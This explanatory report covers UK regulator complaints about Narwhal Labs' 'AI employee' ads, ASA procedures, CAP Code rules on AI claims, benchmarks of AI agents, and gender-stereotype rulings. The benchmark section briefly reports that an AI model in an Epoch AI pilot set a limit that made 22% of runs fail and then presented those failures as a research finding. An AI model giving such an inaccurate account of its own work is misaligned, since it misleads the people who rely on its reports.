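# The April 2026 UK complaints about Narwhal Labs' "AI employee" advertising

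## The complaints and how the UK regulator handles them

In April 2026 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's independent advertising regulator, received complaints about a campaign by the company Narwhal Labs. The campaign promoted an AI "employee", a marketing name for software sold as doing a worker's job, with the message that it never asks for a raise. Critics called the campaign sexist.

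That outline is unconfirmed, and the details that would decide a complaint are not established. They include the ad's full wording and images, where it ran, how many people complained, and whether the software had a female persona, meaning a human-like identity built from a name, face, voice or stated gender. It is unclear whether the complainants shared the critics' objection, since people also complain to the ASA about ads they think are misleading or harmful. Narwhal Labs' reply, if any, and the outcome are also unknown. These gaps matter most for the charge of sexism, because a line about pay rises reads differently beside a woman's face than beside a logo.

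The path that such a complaint takes is much clearer, because the ASA publishes its procedures.

### The regulator and its rulebook

The British advertising industry created the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) in 1961 and the ASA in 1962. CAP, whose members represent advertisers, agencies and media owners, writes the CAP Code for ads outside television and radio, and the ASA enforces it. A levy on advertising spending funds the work, and a separate finance board collects the money. CAP's *How the system works* presents this arrangement as a safeguard for the ASA's independent judgement. CAP and the ASA share one staff, however.

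The Code covers posters, newspapers, cinema, email, websites and social media, and since 2011 the ASA's remit has included companies' claims on their own sites and accounts. For television and radio, the ASA works under an arrangement with Ofcom, the statutory communications regulator, and follows parallel complaint procedures. Some advertising falls outside the ASA's remit. Campaigners pointed this out in 2025 after the ASA advertised that it regulates ads "across all media", as the Solicitors Journal's *Regulator in the firing line* recounts. Whether the ASA had any power over the Narwhal Labs campaign could therefore depend on where the ads ran.

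The *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025* commits both bodies to applying the Codes fully to ads for AI. An ad for an AI employee therefore has to satisfy the ordinary rules on misleading claims and rule 4.9, which bars gender stereotypes likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence.

Staff do the casework, but the ASA Council, acting as a jury, decides formal investigations. It has 12 members besides its chair, Baroness Nicky Morgan, and two-thirds of them are independent of the advertising industry, according to the ASA.

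### Assessment

Complaining to the ASA is free. The complainant sends in the ad, or a link and a screenshot, with a note of when and where it appeared, usually within three months of its last appearance. If the ad has changed and nobody kept a copy, the ASA may be unable to act. The ASA asks for no more than three points of complaint about a campaign, according to its *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*. It normally keeps members of the public anonymous, but it names campaign groups and other organisations with a clear interest in the result.

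The current edition of these procedures took effect on 29 May 2026, after the complaints about Narwhal Labs. The ASA's *Updates to complaint handling procedures* lists mostly changes of detail, such as when to name a complainant and when to accept late evidence. None adds or removes a stage, so a complaint made in April should have gone through much the same process.

Staff check whether the ad is within the ASA's remit and then whether it appears to break the Code. If it does not, they aim to close the case within 15 working days, and the complainant may hear nothing beyond an automatic reference number. The ASA's *Complaints and investigations* reports that around 80% of complaints raise no issue under the rules. If staff see no likely breach but think the case should be decided at a higher level, they can ask the Council to confirm that there is no case to answer. The Council can disagree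 and order an investigation.

An apparent breach does not guarantee an investigation either. Staff weigh it against four prioritisation principles:

- what harm or detriment has occurred or might occur;
- the risk of acting compared with the risk of not acting;
- the likely impact of stepping in;
- how much of the ASA's resource would be proportionate to the problem.

They can revisit that judgement at any time while the case is open.

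The ASA can act on a single complaint. A large number of complaints can indicate that something needs a look, but it does not decide the case, because a campaign that angers thousands of people may still comply with the Code. The ASA is wary of petitions and template emails for the same reason.

When journalists ask about a prominent campaign, the ASA's press office will confirm how many complaints it has received, what kind they are and what stage the case has reached. News reports that the ASA has "received complaints" refer to the earliest stage, and staff could still close the file a fortnight later.

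### Settling a case without a ruling

If a possible breach does not justify an investigation, ASA staff send the advertiser an Advice Notice that explains the problem and how to comply. The ASA does not ask the advertiser to promise anything. Its target for these cases is 25 working days.

In an informal investigation, which goes a step further, the ASA asks the advertiser for an assurance that it will amend or withdraw the ad, and closes the case once it receives one. It aims to do this within 35 working days. The ASA says it prefers persuasion and considers this route more appropriate in many cases. Typical reasons are that the advertiser has already fixed the problem, the complaints are too few or too minor to justify more, or there is no pressing need to establish a policy on the issue.

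The Council does not rule on these cases, so the public learns little about them. The ASA publishes the advertiser's name and, if a journalist asks, briefly describes the ad and the complaint. The ASA's *Rulings* (2025) for 10 September summarises the fault for each of the three advertisers with full rulings against them that week, while another twelve cases appear under the heading "Informally resolved".

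### Formal investigation

In a formal investigation, the ASA first sends the advertiser a summary of the complaint and the relevant rules, sometimes with a provisional view of whether the complaint will succeed. The advertiser has five working days to reply in what the ASA calls a standard harm and offence case, and seven in a complex one or in a case about misleading claims. A complaint of sexism would normally fall under harm and offence, while a complaint that software cannot do an employee's job would fall under misleading claims, and one ad can attract both. The investigation ends with a Council decision and a published ruling.

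The advertiser's reply has to be complete. Advertisers must already hold documentary evidence for any claim that can be objectively proved, and if they rely on research, the ASA asks for whole studies with the relevant sections marked. It ordinarily refuses material that arrives later unless the advertiser could not reasonably have foreseen the need for it. The ASA warns that it can find an advertiser in breach solely for failing to reply promptly. In harm and offence cases, ASA staff also send a summary of the complaint to the media that carried the ad.

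Most ads can keep running until the ASA rules. In exceptional circumstances, chiefly where public harm is likely, the ASA can direct the advertiser to suspend an ad before then. The chair must agree to this after consulting the chief executive, one independent Council member and one industry member.

Staff then write a draft recommendation that the Council uphold the complaint, uphold it in part or not uphold it. Upholding a complaint means finding that the ad broke the rules. The advertiser and the main complainant normally have five working days to comment. An advertiser that wants to defend its ad must do so fully at this point, even if the draft is in its favour, because the Council can reject the draft. There are no oral hearings. Council members receive the papers online and rule weekly, and if they are divided they vote the following week. They discuss a minority of cases face to face,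 generally those likely to affect the industry most.

The ASA usually publishes the ruling within 14 calendar days of the decision and leaves it on its website for five years. It aims to complete the whole process within 60 working days for standard harm and offence cases and 115 for other cases. Once it has confirmed to the press that it is investigating, it makes no further comment until it publishes the ruling.

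### Review and enforcement

Either side can ask for an independent review within 21 days of the letter announcing the Council's decision. The reviewer, currently the former senior civil servant Sarah Munby, looks for a substantial flaw in the decision or the process, or for relevant new evidence that nobody could reasonably have supplied earlier. She can send a case back to the Council but cannot overturn its ruling, which normally stands while she considers the request. She can also review a Council decision not to investigate, but not complaints that staff closed on their own authority. Most disappointed complainants therefore cannot ask her for a review and can only use the ASA's service complaints procedure.

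When the Council upholds a complaint, the advertiser must change or withdraw the ad, and the ASA asks for a written assurance that it will do so. Most advertisers comply. If one refuses, the case can pass to CAP's Compliance team. Under CAP's *Non-broadcast compliance procedures*, the team typically gives the advertiser 24 hours to comply if there has been an investigation. If the advertiser misses the deadline, the team can ask a social media platform or other publisher to take the ad down.

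The main sanction CAP describes is bad publicity from the ruling itself, which may not deter an advertiser that wants attention. Fines are not among the sanctions it describes. CAP and the poster companies can make an advertiser submit its future posters for checking, usually for two years, if the ASA rules against one of its posters for serious or widespread offence and the advertiser seems to have broken the Code deliberately to generate complaints and notoriety. CAP can also warn media owners not to sell space to an advertiser that persistently ignores the rules.

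Trading Standards, the local authority service that enforces consumer law, backs up the ASA and can seek a court injunction. The ASA's *Trading Standards referrals* describes referral as a step for advertisers who continue misleading advertising after the ASA's own sanctions have failed. Trading Standards then decides for itself whether to act. This route is poorly suited to an ad that offends without misleading anyone, and CAP notes that taste and decency are extremely difficult to judge in law. In practice, the regulator's power over a sexist but truthful ad comes mostly from publicity and from limiting access to advertising space.

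### How complaints ended in 2025

In 2025, the ASA resolved 40,119 complaints concerning 25,397 ads. It formally investigated 383 of those ads, or 1.5%, and at least partly upheld complaints against 279 of them. The breakdown below comes from the ASA's *2025 Complaints and Cases by Media*, which counts each ad as a case.

| Outcome | Complaints | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Not investigated | 36,378 | 22,220 |
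| Informal investigation | 3,141 | 2,794 |
| Formal investigation: upheld at least in part | 404 | 279 |
| Formal investigation: not upheld | 115 | 30 |
| Formal investigation: withdrawn | 81 | 74 |
| Total | 40,119 | 25,397 |

The Council found a breach in about nine of every ten cases it decided. The rate was high mainly because staff had already closed the weak complaints and settled many of the easy ones before cases reached the Council. Informal investigations outnumbered formal ones by more than seven to one, and nearly all the informal ones (2,728 of 2,794) ended with the advertiser taking some action.

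The same figures support the ASA's claim that it does not decide cases by the number of complaints. The ads it ruled against drew an average of 1.4 complaints each, and the ads it cleared drew 3.8. With only 30 cleared ads, a few unpopular campaigns could account for the gap, but there is no sign that more complaints make the ASA more likely to rule against an ad.

In 2025, 65% of non-broadcast complaints claimed that an ad was misleading. Only 7% involved offence, compared with 26% of complaints about television and radio. The ASA also spends less of its effort on complaints than it used to. Casework fell from 67% of its regulatory resource in 2012 to 38% by the end of 2025, according to the ASA and CAP, as staff turned to monitoring ads on their own initiative. Advertisers changed or removed 22,383 ads in 2025 because of the system's work, and at most about 3,000 of those can have come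 from the investigations in the table.

If the ASA formally investigated an April complaint about the Narwhal Labs campaign and met its targets, the case would have finished by about the end of July 2026 if it was standard, or mid-October if it was complex. The ASA met its target in 89% of formal non-broadcast investigations in 2025, so the lack of a ruling by the winter would suggest that no formal investigation had been completed. It would not show whether staff saw no breach, sent an Advice Notice or persuaded the company to alter the ad. The ASA would name the company on its website after an informal resolution, but its procedures do not provide for such a notice when staff close a complaint or give advice.

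## What advertisers claim when they sell an AI employee

"AI employee" has no fixed technical meaning. Products sold under this name are usually AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that work through a series of steps, such as looking up a company and emailing its buyer, without a person directing each one. Artisan, a San Francisco start-up, sells agents to sales teams. It calls its products "Autonomous digital workers that do real jobs" in *Applied AI*, an engineering vacancy on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and describes Ava, its first agent, as a teammate and not a tool.

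An advertiser who uses the term "AI employee" may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that the software does certain tasks, such as drafting emails or booking meetings. A bolder claim is that it does a whole job, so the buyer can employ one fewer person. The third is that the software is better than a worker because it makes no demands.

Buyers can check claims about tasks and jobs against results, but they can't check the claim about demands this way, because it is true of all software. A spreadsheet never asks for a raise either, but nobody would advertise one that way. The line makes sense only if the reader pictures a person who does ask for raises and sees the asking as a nuisance. The comparison also works only if the software and the person do the same job, since otherwise the buyer would save nothing. The line can therefore suggest that the software replaces a worker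 without the advertiser saying so. As a promise about cost, it is weaker than it sounds, because a software company can raise its subscription price without asking the buyer.

### Artisan's "Stop Hiring Humans" campaign

Artisan made the same kind of joke about eighteen months before the complaints about Narwhal Labs, though the two campaigns are connected only by that resemblance. Few people noticed Artisan's earlier slogans, such as "Be more productive", according to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*. The company's chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, then decided to play on people's fear of losing their jobs to AI, and the new campaign began in October 2024.

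Ads reading "Stop Hiring Humans" went up on bus shelters, buildings and freeway billboards across San Francisco. Others read "Artisans won't complain about work-life balance" and promised that Artisans would never turn up hungover or claim on a Zoom call that their webcam was broken. Many showed Ava as a woman and invited companies to interview "the AI BDR", or business development representative, a junior salesperson who finds potential customers and arranges meetings. PetaPixel's *Billboards Around San Francisco Urge You to 'Stop Hiring Humans'* reports Carmichael-Jack's explanation that it made sense to humanise the product because people still want to work with humans. Gazetteer SF, a local news site, mocked the choice of a woman for a service role.

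The jokes about hangovers and webcams were as safe as a joke about pay rises, because software has neither problem. Artisan also made claims that a buyer could test. According to PetaPixel, it said its sales agent worked with "no human input" and cost 96% less than hiring a person for the same job.

The public reaction was furious. Landymore's *Humans Alarmed at AI Company's "Stop Hiring Humans" Billboards* described angry threads on Reddit and a bus-stop poster that someone had smashed and torn down. A widely criticised photograph showed a dishevelled man beside one of the signs, in a city with a large homeless population. Carmichael-Jack said he received thousands of death threats. The US senator Bernie Sanders asked how displaced workers would survive without jobs or income.

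Artisan took the campaign to New York anyway, with ads in Times Square, along the High Line and at Manhattan bus stops. Carmichael-Jack told a reporter that the people who saw the ads in the street mattered less than those who photographed and shared them. By September 2026, Il Foglio's *Three billboards outside San Francisco, California* (2026) had traced San Francisco's fashion for AI billboards using the word "human" back to Artisan.

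Artisan kept hiring people throughout. In December 2024 Carmichael-Jack said he did not think companies should stop hiring humans. Later, when Artisan had 35 staff and was looking for 22 more, some of them in sales, he conceded that the slogan "was mostly just for attention". Y Combinator now lists Artisan's team size as 50.

The fullest retreat came in *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards*, an essay that Carmichael-Jack published in May 2026. He updated it in August, when Artisan retired the slogan and announced that it was hiring its first human BDR. "We don't automate the whole role," he wrote. Ava handles the mass emailing, list-building and record-keeping, and people make the phone calls. He also wrote that every customer he had watched had more people in its sales and marketing teams after a year with Ava. This is a seller's account of its own customers, and he gave no figures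 for the growth. Even so, his account is hard to reconcile with the earlier promise that the product needs no human input and does the same job as a person.

### Provocation as a defence

Carmichael-Jack calls the billboards a provocation that worked because people found them uncomfortable, and this defence has some merit. A small company has to get noticed, and Artisan's polite slogans had failed. Few employers would take three words on a billboard as a staffing policy. The ads also got people arguing about a real issue. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University who studies the monitoring of workers, said that campaigns like this force people to confront their attitudes to human workers. Carmichael-Jack also has some grounds for criticising the job itself. He says that the average BDR stays about 14 months and that burnout is the main reason for leaving, and he wants shorter working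 weeks and a generous universal income.

But none of that was on the billboards. He admits they had no room for the product's limits, and the essay explaining those limits appeared about a year and a half after the campaign began. Most people who walked past the posters were never going to buy sales software. Gizmodo's reading at the time was that the campaign was meant to annoy them and get them to spread the message.

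The evidence that the campaign worked comes from Artisan. Its estimates of the audience have ranged from tens of millions to billions of impressions, and Carmichael-Jack credits the slogan with millions of dollars in recurring revenue. Artisan also raised more than $35 million from investors and relaunched its product, so it is hard to tell how much of its growth came from the campaign.

The defence that an ad was "just for attention" might excuse "Stop Hiring Humans", but not a claim that software costs 96% less than a person. It would help little in a UK case about misleading claims. CAP's *Misleading advertising*, the relevant section of the CAP Code, says the ASA rules on an ad's likely effect on consumers, not on the marketer's intentions. In a case about offence, an advertiser that deliberately provokes complaints risks the compulsory poster checks that CAP and the poster companies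 can impose.

The Code protects advertisers with unpopular opinions. CAP states that the ASA will not use the Code to diminish freedom of speech unjustifiably and does not arbitrate between conflicting ideologies, so an ad does not break the rules merely by supporting automation.

### What the CAP Code requires of AI claims

AI employees are sold to companies, and the Code covers business-to-business ads. It defines a consumer as anyone likely to see an ad, "whether in the course of business or not". The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which the ASA takes into account when it rules on misleading ads, is narrower. CAP notes that "consumers" in that Act are people acting outside their business. An ad that only employers see could therefore break the Code without triggering the Act's consumer protections.

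Most AI advertising in the UK seems to be aimed at businesses. The ASA's *'AI' as a Marketing Term* (2024) found about 16,000 different paid ads relating to AI between July and September 2024, using a monitoring system that processes over 3 million ads a month. Business-to-business products, such as accounting software, cybersecurity and office productivity tools, accounted for 68% of them, or 10,900 ads from 1,800 advertisers. New kinds of AI product, such as chatbots and AI tutors, made up 13%, and familiar consumer goods with added AI features 9%. The ASA looked only at online ads, sorted them by subject and did not test whether their claims were true. It also did not count ads for AI employees separately, so the review cannot show how common that pitch was or how often it misled anyone.

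The Code applies the same rules to AI as to other products. Advertisers must hold evidence for objective claims and must not mislead people by exaggerating what a product can do. The ASA's *AI as a marketing term* says advertisers should not claim to use AI when they do not, overstate what the technology can currently achieve, or say without good evidence that an AI product does something better than a non-AI one. They also cannot blame an outside developer if the product fails, or plead that they do not know how to test it, which is difficult for a small company that builds its agent on another firm's model.

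The ASA enforces these rules in ads aimed at businesses. In October 2025 it ruled against motivational speaker Tony Robbins's company, Robbins Research International, over an ad claiming that a course would let owners grow their businesses by 30% or more overnight. According to CAP's advice on exaggeration, the company lacked adequate evidence that such results were typical.

Advertisers do not have to prove puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that the average consumer is unlikely to take literally. The ASA's *The Best Guide to Objective vs Subjective Claims in the Universe* gives the example of a company that promises to "always be there" for its customers, which does not commit it to existing forever. "Never asks for a raise" is probably just as safe under the rules on misleading claims, since it is either literally true or an obvious joke. The ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence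 in Ads* acknowledges that vague promises about productivity may also pass as puffery.

"Employee" is a riskier word. Under the Code a claim can be implied, and a product's name can itself be a claim. In 2020 the razor company Friction Free Shaving told the ASA that nobody would take "friction free" literally, because no razor can shave without friction, and that the words referred to the ease of buying razors online. The ASA decided that, in an ad for shaving products, people were likely to read them as a factual claim about the shave. Likewise, in an ad for software that does office work, a buyer might reasonably take "employee" to mean that the product can do an employee's job, even if the seller argues that nobody believes a program is literally an employee. CAP's advice cites no ruling on the phrase "AI employee", and much would depend on the rest of the ad.

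Qualifying a claim in small print might not protect an advertiser. An ad for another business course promised £20,000 to £30,000 a month for four hours' work a day, with a note that such earnings were not typical. The ASA found that the note contradicted the main claim and ruled against the ad. It could rule the same way on an ad that tells employers to replace their staff but adds lower down that the software does only part of the role.

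Comparing software with people only on pay and whether they complain is also one-sided, because the advertiser has picked the features on which software cannot do worse. The Code says advertisers must not choose the elements of a comparison to give themselves an unrepresentative advantage. But that rule concerns competitors, and it is doubtful whether a job applicant counts as one.

These rules apply to the ad, not the product. The ASA accepts that people may object to a product itself, but it lets legitimate businesses advertise responsibly. It therefore cannot uphold a complaint that nobody should sell software to replace workers. It can consider a complaint that an ad overstates what the software does or presents it in an offensive or harmful way. In those cases, the product matters only as evidence. When 22 people complained about an ad for a robotic puppy supposedly so realistic that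 it had fooled a vet, the ASA upheld the complaints because of what the ad led people to expect.

### How well AI agents do whole jobs

An advertiser that claims its product can replace a worker needs evidence about that product. Independent tests of general-purpose AI agents still give an idea of how hard it is for an agent to replace a worker, and how quickly that is changing.

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark of the same name, made up of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to audio, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An AI agent succeeds on a project only if human judges find its work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude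 Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. The Center also tried an AI judge, which scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while the human judges scored it at 6.3%. A company that relied on an AI judge to measure its AI employee could believe a claim that its customers would quickly find to be false.

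Freelance projects are still easier to hand over than jobs. They come with a brief and the files they need, which is why Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on such tests would not imply that AI could automate whole professions. *WorkWorlds* (2026) measures part of this difference. Agents met 76.7% of the criteria when they were given materials an expert had prepared for the task, but only 68.0% when they had to work with everything an employee in the role could see.

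The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. They count that as failure, because a manager would have sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. The staff did drop one task, making basic charts, from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the newer models met the employee standard either.

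The most favourable result comes from ORGWorld, a test that looks more like a job. It puts an agent through a simulated nine-hour day at a company with 15 simulated colleagues, a 29-document handbook and new requests that can arrive during the day. The agent passes only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of its days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. An employer would not keep a person who failed three days in ten, but the top score is remarkable for software. The spread shows how much an AI employee's performance depends on the model it runs on.

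None of these studies tested Ava or anything from Narwhal Labs. A specialised sales agent might do better than a general model at its narrow job, or it might do worse because it runs on an older, cheaper model. The ASA would want evidence of the results customers typically get. In 2018 it ruled against an ad that called the contraceptive app Natural Cycles "highly accurate", partly because the app was much less effective in typical use than in perfect use, which only 9.6% of users achieved. The same objection could apply to a polished demonstration of an AI employee.

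Advertisers must also have their evidence before they publish. If an ad in April 2026 claimed that software could do a whole job, the advertiser could not defend the claim with results from a better model that December.

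## When a gender stereotype in an ad breaks the rules

An ad for an AI employee can break the CAP Code even if every claim in it has good evidence, because rule 4.9 covers how ads portray men and women, whatever they sell. The rule, in the Code's *Harm and Offence* section, bans gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm, or likely to cause serious or widespread offence. It came into force on 14 June 2019, along with an identically worded rule for television and radio. Several leading cases concern television ads, but their reasoning also applies to posters and online ads because the same guidance covers both rules.

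### Harm and offence

Before 2019 the ASA could act against sexist ads only under general rules on offence and social responsibility. It reviewed the evidence on gender stereotypes in advertising in 2017, and CAP's *Regulatory Statement* (2018) concluded that certain stereotypes needed a specific rule because they were sufficiently likely to lead indirectly to real harm. An ad can reinforce a damaging idea without offending anybody. For example, a commercial in which only women clean will not shock a viewer who has always assumed that cleaning is women's work.

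CAP interprets harm broadly. Its *Advertising guidance on depicting gender stereotypes likely to cause harm* covers stereotypes that reinforce people's beliefs about how they should look and behave because of their gender. These can lower self-esteem and limit people's aspirations and ability to progress, at work and in private life. The evidence behind the rule included the shortage of women in science, engineering and corporate leadership. An ad that made women feel they should not ask for more money would therefore cause the kind of harm CAP wanted to prevent, but it is much less clear whether a joke about software has that effect.

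CAP called advertising one contributing factor among many and said harmful stereotypes were not endemic in ads. Its consultation drew 81 responses. Some respondents called the rule unwarranted, while others wanted it to require positive, progressive portrayals. CAP rejected such a requirement, saying quotas could infringe commercial freedom of expression, and adopted the rule as proposed. When the rule took effect, the ASA stressed in *Ban on harmful gender stereotypes in ads comes into force* that it did not ban stereotypes outright. Simkins reported in *ASA review of rules prohibiting gender stereotyping in advertising* (2021) that a 12-month review had finished, and the rule's wording is still the same.

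The second ground, offence, overlaps with rule 4.1, which prohibits serious or widespread offence of any kind. The ASA judges offence by context, medium, audience, product and prevailing standards, and CAP accepts that an ad may be distasteful without breaking the rule. In 2023, the ASA cleared an ad by Eliza Rose Watson, a model on the adult site OnlyFans, while acknowledging that some people might dislike it. CAP warns that material suitable for a magazine with the right readers may be unacceptable on a poster that anyone can see. The same joke about an AI employee could therefore be riskier on a station poster than in a trade magazine.

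The ASA can find that an ad is likely to cause widespread offence even when only one person has complained, as it did in 2024 with an ad for the dating site Seeking.com. However, a complainant does not have to show offence. Four of the best-known rulings against ads (PeoplePerHour, JML, Volkswagen and Philadelphia cheese) rest on likely harm alone.

### What the guidance tells advertisers to avoid

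CAP distinguishes between gender-stereotypical roles and characteristics. A role is an occupation or position that people usually associate with one gender, such as a woman looking after children or a man providing the family's income. A characteristic is an attribute or way of behaving, such as sensitivity in women or assertiveness in men. An ad for an AI employee could involve both if it gave a secretary's job to a female persona and praised her for being agreeable.

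Ads may show either. Problems arise, according to CAP, when an ad suggests that a role or characteristic is:

- always uniquely associated with one gender;
- the only option available to one gender; or
- never carried out or displayed by another gender.

When applying these tests, the ASA considers what the whole ad suggests, including who appears, what they are doing and who is missing. Hardly any ads would fail if the tests covered only explicit claims, since advertisers rarely state a stereotype outright. The ASA is likely to consider a stereotype from the point of view of the people being stereotyped. For a female persona, that means considering how women would see the ad, even if it is aimed at employers who would find it funny.

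CAP says that humour or "banter" is unlikely to excuse an unacceptable portrayal, and that adding a second stereotype, such as one about age or maternity, can make a gender stereotype worse. Its examples of likely breaches include ads that show a man unable to change a nappy because he is a man, and ads that mock people for not conforming to what others expect of their gender. Advertisers may still show only one gender, and they may use a stereotype to challenge it. This guidance does not bind the ASA Council, which decides each case on its facts.

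### Gendered words and helpful women

The ruling closest to the case of an AI employee ad concerns PeoplePerHour, a website where businesses hire freelancers. Its poster on the London Underground in November 2019 showed a woman with the words "You do the girl boss thing. We'll do the SEO thing." SEO (search engine optimisation) means making a website easier to find through search engines. Nineteen people complained that the poster patronised women in business and implied they were bad with technology.

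PeoplePerHour replied that it had meant to celebrate entrepreneurs and that "girl boss" referred to a book and a popular movement. It conceded that the result might seem sexist, removed the word "girl" and apologised. The ASA still upheld the complaint. It reasoned that using "girl boss" instead of "boss" implied that the woman's gender was relevant to how she did the job and that a female boss was an exception. Calling an adult a girl also made her seem a novelty, someone playing at the role. The ASA thought many people who saw the poster would not have known the book.

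The ASA's reading of the second sentence is more surprising, because "We'll do the SEO thing" does not mention gender. The ASA decided that, after "girl boss", the line was likely to mean that female bosses in particular needed help with IT. A harmless line can evidently take on a gendered meaning from the words around it, so an advertiser could not safely argue that "never asks for a raise" is neutral if the rest of the ad is about a woman. One important difference is that the woman in PeoplePerHour's ad was the customer, while the woman in an ad for an AI employee would be the product.

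Two later cases involved women helping other people. In January 2024, JML ran a television ad in which several women described how they used a cleaning tool. The company had lost a case in 2021 over an earlier ad for the same tool, so it added a male presenter for balance. The ASA did not accept that he balanced the ad, because he demonstrated the tool as part of his job while the women talked about cleaning their own homes. A female host stood beside him, watching and assisting, and the ASA said that in that setting she reinforced the harmful stereotype that it is a woman's role to assist men.

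The ASA had already banned a TikTok post by the dating site Match.com over a gender stereotype. ITV News' *TikTok post by dating site Match.com banned for perpetuating harmful gender stereotypes* (2022) describes a woman making her partner a drink, preparing towels for after his shower and setting up the television for his football match. Match.com pointed out that the post belonged to a three-video story in which the man also did things for her. Because the ad itself showed none of this, the ASA thought it reinforced the idea that women should be subservient to men, as the ASA's *Charm Over Alarm* later reminded advertisers.

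These two rulings make it harder to present a female assistant as a harmless convention, but they do not prohibit one. In both cases the ASA objected to how the ad divided work between women and men, and an ad showing only a female assistant would not show that division.

### Contrasts between men and women

On 14 August 2019 the ASA published two rulings about ads that showed men and women doing stereotypical things. It upheld the complaints against Volkswagen and rejected those against Nestlé's Buxton water.

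Volkswagen's television ad for an electric car opened with two climbers in a tent fixed to a cliff, followed by two male astronauts and a male para-athlete doing the long jump. It ended with a woman reading on a bench beside a pram as the car went quietly past. Volkswagen said the ad was about adapting to change, including becoming a parent, and that one of the climbers was a woman. But she was asleep in a brief shot, and the ASA thought many viewers would not notice her. It also thought the earlier scenes celebrated achievement, while the final one was there to show how quiet the car was. The ASA decided that directly contrasting men having adventures with a woman looking after a baby made these roles seem exclusive to each gender.

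Buxton's ad followed a female ballet dancer, a male drummer and a male rower from early practice to success. The ASA agreed that all three activities were stereotypical, but it cleared the ad because the dancer had to work as hard as the men and showed the same drive and talent. The ASA's *Gender stereotyping*, a set of lessons from the rule's first year, compares the two cases because status mattered more than the choice of activity, and the woman in the Buxton ad was not there to make the men look impressive.

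The 2024 Seeking.com case also depended on status. The ad showed a grey-haired man in a business suit running along a beach, chased by four young women in swimwear. The company behind it, W8 Tech Cyprus, said the ad was ironic because men usually outnumber women on dating sites, and that women had written and directed it. It also argued that restricting such ads would limit women's choices about whom to date. The ASA focused on the contrast in age and clothing. It held that the ad presented men as valuable for their intelligence and success and women for their looks, and that it was likely to cause harm and widespread offence.

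### When a joke helps

An advertiser accused of sexism over a line about pay rises would probably say it was only a joke. Mondelez used this defence in 2019 for a television ad for Philadelphia cheese. In the ad, two new fathers in a restaurant became so absorbed in their lunch that the food conveyor belt carried their babies away. At the end, one of them said, "Let's not tell mum." Mondelez argued that the joke would have worked equally well with mothers, and that it had chosen fathers to avoid the stereotype of women doing all the childcare.

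The ASA accepted that the ad was light-hearted and that the babies did not seem to be in danger. But in the first scene a mother handed over one of the babies, and that scene and the last line together implied that the men failed because they were men. The humour depended on the audience knowing the stereotype of the useless father, so it could not excuse the ad.

A month later the ASA cleared a radio ad for Foster's lager. A caller named Colin told two Australian presenters that his girlfriend of four years wanted to move in. They advised him to pretend to be renovating his flat and to wear a toolbelt everywhere, including to salsa dancing. Three people complained that the ad portrayed men as afraid of commitment and women as desperate to settle down. The ASA acknowledged that these were well-established stereotypes but, according to CAP, thought listeners would recognise the familiar characters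 and absurd advice as a self-aware parody. The law firm Lewis Silkin also noted in the advertiser's favour that the ad was about one particular man, and that a woman who raises the subject after four years hardly seems desperate.

In Lewis Silkin's view, the ad had not suggested a harmful stereotype, so there was none for the humour to excuse. That view reconciles the Foster's and Philadelphia rulings coherently, but the distinction between them is slight. The Independent's *Gender stereotype advertising bans set ‘concerning’ precedent, say advertisers* reported the industry's unease at the rulings against Volkswagen and Mondelez. A 2019 post on the media law blog Inforrm also questioned the Philadelphia decision, arguing that a mother could just as easily say "Let's not tell dad" without anyone seeing a slur on mothers.

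The ASA has continued to clear some comic portrayals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ASA Rulings On Gender Stereotypes, Sexualisation And Objectification In Ads* (2023) describes a Toyota ad in which a woman gave a comically irrelevant explanation of a hybrid car. The ASA did not uphold the complaint, which the law firm takes to mean that a stereotype may be acceptable if it is a one-off or plainly absurd. A joke about an AI employee has nothing to do with gender if the humour comes from software having no use for money, but if it comes from the idea of a woman who knows her place, the advertiser is in the same position as Mondelez.

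### Whether a character who is not real can carry a stereotype

The characters in the ads described so far were all human. An advertiser could object that software with a woman's face is not a woman, so it cannot be a stereotype of one.

The ASA has rejected the general form of this argument. In 2021 it ruled on a YouTube ad for a game by GOAT Company that showed two animated women bouncing to music in see-through lingerie. The ASA found that the ad "objectified and stereotyped women" and was likely to cause harm and serious offence. CAP now advises that rule 4.9 covers animated characters if the effect is to present people as sexual objects. A drawing can therefore carry a stereotype, but the GOAT case was about sexualisation, in which the picture itself is the problem. It is of little help in judging a fully dressed AI assistant with a pleasant manner.

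Two rulings on AI products have the same limitation, because both ads combined the language of work with sexual images. An ad by Metamind AI, seen in July 2024, offered AI characters with labels such as "Nurse" and "Career Women", and the ASA objected to its use of tropes from pornography. An ad for the SoulTalk app in January 2026 said that an "AI assistant" wanted to send the viewer a photo, and the ASA objected that it presented women as content to accept or decline.

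A ruling on an EverAI ad is much more relevant to the question. UKTN's *UK regulator bans ‘offensive’ and ‘objectifying’ AI advert* (2026) reported it in August 2026, about four months after the complaints about Narwhal Labs. The Facebook ad invited people to create an AI girlfriend on EverAI's Candy AI app, with the lines "You choose how she will look" and "text her, call her, control her." It also claimed that she would do anything for the user and always wanted attention.

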